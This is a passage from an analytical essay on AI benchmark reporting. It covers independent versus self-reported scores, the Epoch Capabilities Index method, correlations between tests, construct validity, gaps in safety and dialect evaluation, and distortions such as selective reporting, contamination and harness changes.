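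Some tests with different names share questions, so comparing only the names would miss the overlap. Video-MMMU, which tests what a model learns from educational videos, reuses questions from MMMU and MMMU-Pro in its science and engineering section. MathArena runs models on new maths contests, including AIME and HMMT, which developers often report as separate benchmarks.

### When agreement between sources is confirmation

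Two sources that publish the same score confirm it only if different people ran the model. GPQA Diamond scores from Epoch AI's runs appear in its own database and are also used in the Epoch Capabilities Index and Stanford HAI's GPQA chart, so a rise that shows up in all three comes from one set of measurements. Vals AI's run of Gemini 3 Pro does confirm Google's figure, because Vals AI used its own harness and came within one question of Google's result.

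A developer's own figure can spread in the same way. Epoch AI's database includes results from outside sources, which generally don't test every model with the same harness. Epoch AI acknowledges that relying on reported results alone could bias its index, so it adds its own runs and results from independent leaderboards, whose operators publish scores whether they are good or bad. This reduces the effect of selective reporting, but developers' figures remain in the data.

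Reuel and colleagues found that most benchmark results have no independent source. If several websites show one of those scores, they are almost certainly copying the same number.

Sources can also report different scores for the same model on the same test. In its timeline of model releases, Stanford HAI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of "77.2%+" on SWE-bench Verified. Later in the same chapter, a chart from the SWE-bench leaderboard shows a score of 71.4%. The chart includes only runs that used the same agent software, so that differences between scores reflect the models. The timeline doesn't name a source, but its figure probably came from Anthropic. Readers who know only that both sources use SWE-bench Verified might take the gap of about six points for an error, but the two figures probably measure different things. The higher one is closer to what the model can do in a setup chosen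 for it, and the lower one is more useful for comparing it with rivals.

Evaluators who run a test independently still use the same questions and answer key. If the key contains errors, as FutureHouse's review of Humanity's Last Exam suggests, they will all mark some correct answers wrong, and their results will agree with each other.

### A single number for capability

Shared tests also allow researchers to compare models that were never run on the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests that were used. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the five authors.

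The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, D. The predicted score is:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope, α, controls how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A steep slope means most questions are about equally hard, so models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a short period.

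Ho and colleagues estimated the capability numbers in the next table. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The other two tests are made up, with difficulties of 2 and 3 and a slope of 3 each.

| Model | Capability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 33% | 2% |
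| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 92% | 82% | 19% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 93% | 88% | 26% |

For GPT-5 on the medium test, capability minus difficulty is 0.65. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.95, and σ(1.95) is about 0.88. The same difference in capability puts GPT-5 only eight points ahead of GPT-4o on WinoGrande but more than 50 points ahead on the medium test.

The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose a new model has taken only the hard test and scored 60%. The formula gives it a capability of about 3.14, which implies a score of 97% on the medium test. The index uses this method to compare models that have taken different tests, so it depends heavily on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's capability.

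Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together by finding the values that best fit 1,324 published scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 scores, so more than 80% were missing. They included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. The current index has the same minimum, but Epoch AI now uses a different scale and Bayesian statistics, which give a range of uncertainty for each estimate.

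Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort an index value of about 142 on the current scale. The model scored 78% on a set of AIME practice problems and 19% on FrontierMath, so a model with a single index value can have very different scores on different benchmarks.

The model fits most of the benchmarks with many reported scores. On average, it explained 71% of the variance in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures come from the same data used to fit the model, so they probably overstate how well it would predict new scores.

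Its errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trained more for coding and Google DeepMind more for images.

A single number can hide large differences of this kind. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives Mistral Large 4 an overall score of 26.0 on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, with category scores ranging from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on maths tests as a typical model with a general index of 160, but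 less well on other tests.

### How well one test predicts another

If a single capability determined all benchmark scores, any test of suitable difficulty would rank models in the same order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* measures how close the rankings on 17 benchmarks come to this. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI cites this agreement as a reason for building an index around one capability. Each correlation was based on a minimum of five models, so some may be unreliable.

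Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, looked more closely at one pair of tests, the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, using 34 models that ten developers released between June 2024 and March 2026. The best-fitting line was:

GPQA Diamond score = 0.513 × SWE-bench Verified score + 46.4

The correlation was 0.72, which means about 52% of the variance in GPQA scores was explained. In a smaller set of 23 models that included only one version of each release and no unverified scores, the correlation fell to 0.65 and the share explained to 42%.

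The line's predictions typically miss by 8.2 points. For a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified, it predicts 77% on GPQA Diamond, with a 95% range from 61% to 93%. Guessing the average GPQA score for every model would typically miss by about 12 points. Knowing the SWE-bench score therefore reduces the typical error by only about 30%, even though the correlation is 0.72.

The slope is also less certain than Amin reports. He gives it a 95% margin of 0.08, but with 34 models and a correlation of 0.72 the margin should be about 0.18. His figure looks like a standard error. The relationship is still clearly positive. Amin also interprets the results by analogy with phase transitions in physics, but the regression doesn't depend on the analogy.

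Some of the unexplained variation probably comes from how developers ran the tests. Most scores were self-reported, so the harness and settings varied. When Amin compared GPT-5.4 at two levels of computing effort, its position relative to the line moved by 7.8 points, almost as much as the typical error for the whole group. The two abilities may therefore be more closely related than the correlation suggests.

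Among the nine models with scores on GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified, scores on the first two tests had a correlation of 0.89, while SWE-bench Verified had a correlation of 0.65 with each of them. This makes sense because the first two both consist of difficult academic questions. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but academic tests seem more redundant with one another than with a coding test.

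Correlations across a wide range of models are also a poor guide to the best ones. The five models with the highest SWE-bench scores differed by just 1.3 points on that test but by 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond. Someone choosing among those five would learn much more from GPQA, even though the two tests agree fairly well on the other models.

### Why scores move together

Some tests may be redundant if their scores closely track those of other tests, but whether evaluators can safely drop them depends on why the scores are correlated.

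Models may have a real general ability. More computing power and better training methods have made models better at many tasks at once, which would raise scores on unrelated tests. The correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories supports this explanation.

The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task the model can complete, based on how long people take to do it. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates, which combine results from many benchmarks, explained 85% of the variance in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). GPQA Diamond scores alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The combined estimates were therefore more informative about this separate measure than most single benchmarks were.

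Newer models tend to score higher on almost everything. Even if developers improved maths and coding through entirely separate work, scores on both would rise over time, and so correlate across several years of models. Comparing models released around the same time would be a better test of general ability. Amin's data cover less than two years, which reduces this problem, but the models in them still improved a great deal in that time.

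Benchmark scores could also be correlated because developers train their models toward the same targets. Leading developers all want their models to write code and answer difficult science questions, and they know which benchmarks their customers look at. If they all train for these skills, scores on the matching tests will rise together whether or not the models improve at anything else. Epoch AI acknowledges that training for certain benchmarks could lead its index to overestimate some models.

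The differences between companies fit this explanation. Within each developer that had at least four models in Amin's data, the correlation between the two tests was above 0.87, higher than in the group as a whole, but the slopes varied widely. A one-point gain on SWE-bench Verified went with a gain of 1.15 points on GPQA Diamond for Google's models, but only 0.23 points for DeepSeek's. Each estimate comes from a handful of models and will probably change, but the differences suggest that a developer's priorities affect how the two scores move together, which a single general ability wouldn't explain.

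General ability and training for the tests both make scores on popular tests correlate, so it is hard to tell them apart from public scores alone. Private tests would help if they used questions that developers had never seen and had no particular reason to prepare for. General ability would be the better explanation if models ranked in the same order on these as on the public tests, while training for the public tests would be more likely if the order changed a lot.

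The tests themselves may also be too similar. Epoch AI's 17 benchmarks include only tests with results from enough models that were also tested on the others, which favours popular tests. Many popular tests have short questions and answers that a computer can check. Correlations between them don't measure how models would rank on tests of a different kind. Similarity within a category seems to matter, but not very much, since the median correlation is 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. A wider choice of tests might lower the correlation between categories further.

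Some of the less common tests in Stanford HAI's chapter rank models quite differently. Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena's text ratings in early 2026, but correctly read only 8.9% of the analogue clocks in ClockBench, compared with 50.6% for GPT-5.4. Rankings also differ on tests of professional work. In Vals AI's CaseLaw and CorpFin tests, models answer questions about long documents, which are court decisions in CaseLaw and credit agreements in CorpFin. GPT-5.1 came first on CaseLaw with 73.4%, but 13th of the 15 listed models on CorpFin with 63.8%. All 15 CorpFin scores were within about five points, so small changes could reorder them. I would not read much into GPT-5.1's exact position, but the two tests clearly aren't interchangeable.

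All three explanations probably contribute. There is good evidence that the tests evaluators already use most share a general factor, but weaker evidence that tests unlike them would share it too. Amin's prediction errors are also too large for the evidence to justify replacing one common test with another.

### What shared tests make possible

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some tests in common. Epoch AI could compare its GPQA Diamond results with those of eight developers only because their models all had published scores on that test. If every developer had picked a different science test, Epoch AI would have had to set up and run eight tests to check eight claims, and the results still wouldn't have shown which model was best.

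Composite indices also need overlap for a mathematical reason. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the score depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so the researchers had to fix WinoGrande's difficulty at 0.

Suppose American models were tested on one set of benchmarks and Chinese models on a completely different set. Researchers could then raise the estimated capabilities of all the Chinese models by any amount, raise the estimated difficulties of their benchmarks by the same amount, and fit the data equally well. The scores alone could not show which group was stronger. A few models tested on benchmarks from both sets would connect the two scales, and more of them would make the comparison more reliable.

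The connecting tests don't have to be the same for every pair of models. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common, because the older model fails everything on the new tests and the newer one gets nearly everything right on the old ones. Models released in between can link the two models. This works best when evaluators keep running an old test for a while after adopting its replacement, so that enough models have scores on both.

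## What the commonly reported benchmarks leave out

Shared tests let people compare models, but only on what the tests measure, which may be narrower than their names suggest. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this as how far a score counts as evidence for a claim about an ability. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which, like "reasoning" in a language model, can't be observed directly.

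GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. A model gets credit if its answer exactly matches the key. A high score is good evidence of reasoning only if the problems cover its main forms and can't be solved another way, such as from memory.

Researchers check construct validity in several ways. They can check whether the questions cover all the important parts of the ability (content validity) and whether the tasks resemble real use (ecological validity). They can also check whether the scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

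### How often benchmark authors check

Bean and colleagues reviewed how carefully researchers make these checks. They started with 46,114 papers from six major machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened those papers, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

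| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability being tested | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Reused some questions from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

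Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of abilities whose meaning is contested, such as harmlessness. About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues use AIME, the school maths exam, to show the risk of this. Students sit it without a calculator, so it uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could therefore do well on AIME, the most reported benchmark of 2025, and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

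The exact percentages are uncertain because two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample is also limited to conference papers, and major developers don't report results on many of the benchmarks in them. The review is good evidence that benchmark authors often skip validity checks, but it can't show whether a particular popular test is valid.

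### Subjects in the general-knowledge tests

Content validity is the easiest kind of validity to check for the popular tests, because their developers publish the subjects the tests cover. Baack and colleagues checked it for the five most popular general-knowledge benchmarks, leaving out MMMLU because it is a translation of MMLU. About three-quarters of the 2025 announcements included at least one of the top five. The last two columns of the table below add up the published subject shares.

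| Benchmark | Largest subjects | Science, maths and engineering | Humanities and social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Chemistry 47%, physics 43%, biology 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Maths 41%, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10% | 82% | 9% |
| MMMU | Engineering 26%, science 23%, medicine 17% | 49% | 9% |
| MMLU-Pro | Maths 11%, physics 11%, chemistry 9%, law 9% | 48% | 21% |
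| MMLU | Published in broad groups only | 33% | 44% |

Baack and colleagues conclude that these tests are presented as measuring general knowledge or reasoning but mostly use scientific and technical subjects, especially maths. Their pooled count of 42,208 questions only partly supports this. Science, including maths, makes up 30.4% of the questions, and humanities and social sciences make up 18.8%. They describe the humanities and social sciences share as almost half the science share, but it is 62% of it. Adding technology and engineering to science brings the total to 42%, so most of the questions are on other subjects. Maths accounts for about 10%.

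However, the pooled count gives every question equal weight, so the largest tests dominate it. GPQA Diamond, the most popular test among Western developers, has 198 questions, less than 0.5% of the total. Developers publish one score per test, so giving each test equal weight is closer to what readers see. With that weighting, scientific and technical subjects average 62% of a test's questions, and humanities and social sciences average 17%. The claim of a science bias therefore holds for the scores in announcements, but the emphasis on maths comes largely from Humanity's Last Exam.

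The bias also depends on which of the five benchmarks a developer reports. MMLU has the broadest coverage, but frontier developers have largely stopped reporting it. GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, the two with the most science, have stayed in use longer. Newer tests of professional work, such as GDPval and Finance Agent, add some variety, but none of the 12 frontier benchmarks that Wang and colleagues listed that spring is devoted to history, literature or philosophy.

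This may be partly because science questions are easier to grade. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks based at least part of their scoring on exact matches with an answer key. Exact matching suits a calculation better than an interpretation of a poem, so humanities questions added in the same format might test only the recall of names and dates.

Developers may also use a test's score for purposes other than the one it was designed for. GPQA was designed to provide difficult questions for experiments in scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they can't easily check. Google's claim of "PhD-level reasoning" for Gemini 3 Pro is much broader than GPQA, a multiple-choice test in three sciences, can support.

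Four of the five tests emphasise reasoning over knowledge, but Baack and colleagues found that none of them defines the difference. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam try to ensure that their questions require reasoning by making the answers hard to find on the web, but a model can recall an obscure fact without reasoning.

### Whether the labels separate abilities

A narrow choice of subjects would matter less if models ranked in the same order in every subject. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by stated purpose. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, the rankings on two reasoning tests should be more similar to each other than to the ranking on a knowledge test.

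Among the capability tests, model rankings on tests with different labels often agreed about as well as rankings on tests with the same label. This is another sign of redundancy among these tests. It also makes narrow subject coverage somewhat less worrying, because a science-heavy test might rank models much as a broader one would.

However, the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so the labels might matter more among the few models at the top.

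Safety tests with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Desai and colleagues suggest that researchers may define the same safety concept in different ways, so two tests could both be valid and still disagree. A model's score on one bias test would then be poor evidence of its score on another.

### Missing safety and fairness results

According to Baack and colleagues, none of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements tested for bias or safety. Their examples of missing topics are how a model portrays race and gender, and whether it resists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. Their claim is slightly too strong, because they put two benchmarks on health questions in a category that covers both accuracy and safety. Developers also usually publish safety results in model cards, which the dataset excludes.

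Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, looked for results on nine safety and responsible-AI benchmarks for the same seven models as its capability table. The nine are:

- BBQ, for social bias
- HarmBench, Cybench, StrongREJECT and WMDP, for security
- SimpleQA, for factual accuracy
- MakeMePay, for human autonomy
- Toxic WildChat and MakeMeSay, which the chapter lists without assigning them to an area

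Only five of the 63 cells (8%) have ticks, compared with 57% in the capability table. Claude Opus 4.5 has three ticks, and GPT-5.2 and Mistral 3 Large have one each. Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 have none. GPT-5.2 is the only model with a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Stanford HAI chose the list, and developers may have switched to newer tests, since BBQ dates from 2021 and at least six of the others from 2024. Age can't be the whole explanation, because the capability table includes the MMLU family, and MMLU dates from 2020. Saturation may matter more. HELM Safety, a suite from another Stanford group, averages scores on five tests, including BBQ and HarmBench. Most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on the suite, so a developer would gain little by reporting another high score.

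HELM Safety also shows that some of the missing results exist. Its leaderboard includes Llama 4 Maverick and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, which both have empty columns in Stanford HAI's table, so readers can compare these models on BBQ and HarmBench even if their developers never reported a score. The empty cells show what developers leave out of their reports, which is a smaller problem than if nobody had run the tests.

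Another partial explanation from Stanford HAI is that fairness depends on context. A measure that works for a hiring tool may not suit a hospital, so a universal fairness score may not mean much. But the chapter links only one of the nine benchmarks, BBQ, to fairness. Stanford HAI notes that tests of refusals and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) apply more widely, and the cells for those tests are mostly empty too.

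Even a complete BBQ row might not reveal much about bias. BBQ consists of questions about short scenes involving people from different social groups. The text contains the answer to some questions, so careful reading is enough for those. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests. They also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. A developer could raise BBQ accuracy by improving its model's reading and reasoning, without making the model less biased.

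The most important objection is that developers run many of their own safety tests and publish results in model cards. Stanford HAI accepts this but says developers rarely use a common set of tests that would let outsiders compare the results.

### Partial disclosure in model cards

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the model cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological misuse. It covers only those benchmarks. Under STREAM, a report should state, for example, how many questions a test has, how the evaluators ran it and how human experts did on it.

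For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one card met the criterion at least partly, so most of this information could be published. The cards contained much less for any single test. OpenAI's card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long biological-risk questions. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

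No card met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question or described in full how the evaluators tried to get the best performance from the model. None specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusion about risk.

Reed and colleagues give three cases in which a missing detail affects what a reader can conclude:

- **Human scores.** Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version, which makes the model look better than it should.
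- **Question format.** OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory work. It used a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran a harder version in which models had to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.
- **Example questions.** Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers can't tell whether the questions require planning or only the recall of facts.

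The virology case is the most worrying because readers of OpenAI's card would have seen no improvement where there probably was one. This wasn't concealment, since OpenAI disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out. But OpenAI didn't explain in the card that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

All three cards included some version of the virology test, which isn't among Stanford HAI's nine benchmarks, so the table omits at least one safety test that developers share. Their results on it weren't comparable, however, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind used the single-answer format and Anthropic used the harder format. Google DeepMind's card also included parts of WMDP, which is among the nine. The empty column for Gemini 3 could mean that Google DeepMind dropped WMDP or that it published the result somewhere Stanford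 HAI didn't count.

Reed and colleagues helped write STREAM. The three cards came out before it did, so the gaps don't violate a standard the companies had accepted. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They chose these cards partly for being among the most detailed available, so other developers' cards from that period probably disclosed less. In-house testing is a good reason not to read an empty cell as a sign that a developer did no safety work, but it doesn't give outsiders much help in deciding which model is safer.

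### Languages and dialects

Developers report some results in languages other than English. MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, appeared in about a quarter of the 2025 announcements, but a translated test can't measure how well a model handles local knowledge or dialects.

Models can rank differently on tests written for a particular language. HELM Arabic combines seven Arabic benchmarks, including tests of grammar and of safety issues specific to the region. Arabic.ai's LLM-X came first, averaging 0.86 across the seven, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.82 and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.81. Arabic.ai helped develop the leaderboard, so LLM-X's first place needs independent confirmation.

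The ranking of the other two models doesn't have that problem. In Google's comparison on GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.1 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is larger than Gemini 2.5 Flash. On HELM Arabic, GPT-5.1 scored 0.01 lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash. That difference is too small to establish which is better at Arabic, but GPT-5.1's advantage in science clearly didn't carry over.

Local tests don't always change which companies lead. Stanford HAI discusses the Indic LLM Arena, where people compare models in more than 20 Indian languages. The top three models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, all from companies that also lead on English-language tests.

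A Slovenian test shows a much larger effect. It measures common-sense reasoning in both standard Slovenian and the dialect of Cerkno, a town in western Slovenia.

| Model | Standard Slovenian | Cerkno dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 88.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.0% | 53.6% |

Stanford HAI says that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy in a Slovenian dialect. This understates the loss, because each question has two possible answers and guessing would score about 50%. Mistral Medium 3.1 fell from about 90% in standard Slovenian to about 53% in the dialect, losing nearly all of its advantage over guessing. GPT-5's lead over Mistral grew from about 10 points to 35. Someone choosing a model for speakers of the dialect could reasonably judge the two to be close based on the standard test, then find Mistral almost useless in practice.

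## How selective reporting and shared tests change measured progress

When a developer reports that its new model scores ten points higher than the last one, the new model may be more capable, but the gain could have other causes. The developer may have trained the model for that kind of test, or the test's questions may have been in the training data. The new model may have had a better harness, or the developer may have picked tests on which it happened to look good. The table lists a check that would help identify each cause.

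| Possible cause of a higher score | Check that would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| Better ability | The gain also appears on new tests of a different kind |
| Training aimed at the test | The gain carries over to new questions in the same format, but shrinks on other tests of the same ability |
| Contamination | The gain shrinks on new questions in the same format |
| A better harness | The gain shrinks when both models use the same harness |
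| A change in which tests the developer shows | The gain shrinks when someone fixes the list of tests in advance |

These causes often combine, and outsiders rarely have the data to separate them fully. Their importance depends on how concentrated reporting is. A developer that reports the same tests as everyone else has little room to pick favourable ones but a strong reason to train for them, while being free to pick from hundreds of tests makes selective reporting easier and weakens the reason to train for any one test.

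### Picking the best results

Random error alone can make a model look better than its predecessor. Suppose a developer runs a new model on 20 tests. The model hasn't improved, but chance moves each measured change up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. The developer publishes only the five best results. On average, these will be gains of 3.7, 2.8, 2.3, 1.8 and 1.5 points, so the announcement will show an average gain of about 2.4 points.

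Luck of this kind doesn't accumulate, because each model's luck is independent of the previous model's. Five such announcements in a row would report gains adding up to 12 points, while scores on any one test would stay roughly level across all five releases. A long-run chart of a single test is therefore less affected by this problem than a comparison of consecutive releases.

Developers can also report only the tests on which a model's real gains were largest. Suppose the model truly gained 5 points on average, but its true gains varied from test to test with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer reported only the best five of 20 tests, the average reported gain would be about 11 points, more than double the true average. A rerun by Epoch AI or Vals AI would still reproduce every published score.

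Direct evidence of selection comes from Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a few developers test several model variants privately and publish only the rating of their preferred one. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. This practice violates the assumption in Arena's statistical method that the sample of results is unbiased. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers then submitted private variants to the real site and found that selection helped even when the variants were identical or nearly identical.

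A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. Fewer than 25 points separated the top four developers' best models in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI. A selection effect as large as the simulated one could easily decide which developer ranks first. Selection is a weaker explanation for the rise in ratings over several years, unless developers have been testing more and more variants.

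For the best of ten scores to beat their average by 100 points, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65. That seems too wide to come from chance in the voting alone, so much of the simulated gain presumably comes from variants that voters actually preferred. Picking the most popular variant is ordinary product development, but it is unfair that some developers got many private attempts at a public ranking and others didn't.

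Developers also choose when to stop reporting a test. The four frontier developers that Agarwal and Jain surveyed had dropped MMLU and MATH-500, which no longer distinguish between strong models. Dropping them probably hides little, since the missing scores would be close to the maximum. But a results table of only tests with room for improvement will show faster progress than one that keeps the saturated tests, even if all the scores are correct.

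### Training for a test

Baack and colleagues relate this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it. They distinguish between developers using their knowledge of how a test works and the more serious case of developers training on its contents.

A developer that wants a higher score on GPQA Diamond could write thousands of new multiple-choice science questions in the same style and train on them. Researchers call this training on the test task. The model might learn some physics and chemistry, but it would also get practice at the format, and a search for GPQA questions in the training data would find nothing. Training on the test task makes comparisons over time unreliable, because developers only started preparing models for today's tests once those tests became popular. One remedy is to give older and newer models the same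 practice before testing them. If the newer model's lead disappears, the lead came from its earlier practice.

Developers now build large numbers of training tasks for agents. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 tasks for models that work through a computer's command line, which is the kind of work Terminal-Bench tests. The researchers checked their tasks for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings against 3,251 problems from 12 groups of benchmark tasks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. Such a check can find copied or paraphrased problems, but it can't show how much of a later gain on Terminal-Bench would carry over to other kinds of command-line work.

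Training a model for a test is useful if the test resembles work that people want done, such as fixing software. Training for four-option science questions is less useful, because few people need a model to answer them.

### Contamination

Contaminated models can pass simple checks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that a search for matching text misses paraphrased questions, and that test material can also reach a model through datasets derived from a benchmark. A developer can also overfit a test without training on any of its questions, by running it on hundreds of versions of a model and keeping the one with the highest score. The risk of overfitting grows the longer a benchmark stays in use.

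A more direct method is to write new questions that closely match the old ones. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) did this for the part of TruthfulQA that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It checked in four ways that the new questions were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. It then tested 20 models on both sets and defined benchmark inflation as a model's score on the public questions minus its score on the new ones.

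Subtracting one set's score from the other's can detect contamination because a model that had learned about misconceptions in general would do equally well on both sets. A model that had practised the format would also do equally well on both, so the method doesn't detect training on the test task. For three of the models, the researchers also had a measure of how often the model could reproduce test material word for word. All three had substantially inflated scores, but the one that reproduced the most didn't clearly have the most inflation. Three models are too few to show whether inflation rises with the amount reproduced.

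Outsiders have difficulty resolving accusations about newer models. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to improve its leaderboard ranking and said Meta might have trained on test data. Stanford HAI reports that Meta disputed this.

### Harness changes

The harness used to run a model can change its benchmark score substantially. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, its test of whether a model can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% on a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The model and the date were the same, so the harness accounts for the 37-point difference.

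The best score Agarwal and Jain found in August 2026 was 30.2%, for Claude Opus 5. A chart that ran from that score to 99.9% would show a rise of about 70 points. If Claude Opus 5 used the standard setup, the rise on that same setup was about 32 points, and more than half of the rise on the chart would come from the harness.

The higher score is valid for people who use GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's features. But only the score from the common harness is suitable for comparing models, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5's two scores on SWE-bench Verified.

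Scores can also rise when independent evaluators improve their own methods. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade in February 2026 to the software that lets models take actions, the environments they work in and the limits on how much text they can process. When key models were rerun, their performance improved "significantly" even though the models had not changed. Epoch AI's default chart now shows only results from the new version, which keeps the upgrade from looking like progress in the models.

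Developers have also left out different problems from the same benchmark, usually because those problems wouldn't run properly. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified covers 477 of the 500 problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covers 489, while the scores of later Claude models cover all 500. In the worst case, a model that scored 75% on 477 problems would fail the other 23 and score 71.6% on the full set. The true effect is probably much smaller, since 11 of the 16 problems that Epoch AI leaves out had been solved at least once in runs elsewhere.

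### Small differences and saturated tests

Even without any of these distortions, many published differences are too small to mean much. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so one extra correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points. On GPQA Diamond, a model that scores 90% has a standard error of about 2.1 points:

standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198) ≈ 0.021

If the 198 questions are treated as a sample of all the similar questions that could have been written, and two models' errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3 points. A gap of less than 6 points could therefore easily be due to chance. Because the models answer the same questions, the comparison is somewhat more precise than this. Running the test more times reduces the randomness in a model's answers, but not the effect of which questions happen to be on the test.

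Larger tests have much less sampling error. MMLU-Pro has over 12,000 questions, so a model scoring 90% has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The 15 best models in Stanford HAI's chart score between 87% and 91.2%, and some of the gaps between them are statistically significant. But adding questions doesn't correct for errors in the answer key. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a one-point lead may only mean that the leading model matched more of those wrong answers.

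Saturation also changes how fast progress appears. In the formula behind the Epoch index, a benchmark's score rises fastest with capability near 50% and flattens towards 100%. If two benchmarks have the same slope parameter, a small gain in capability raises a score of 50% about five times as much as a score of 95%. Replacing an old test with a harder one can therefore make reported scores rise faster even if the models improve at a constant rate.

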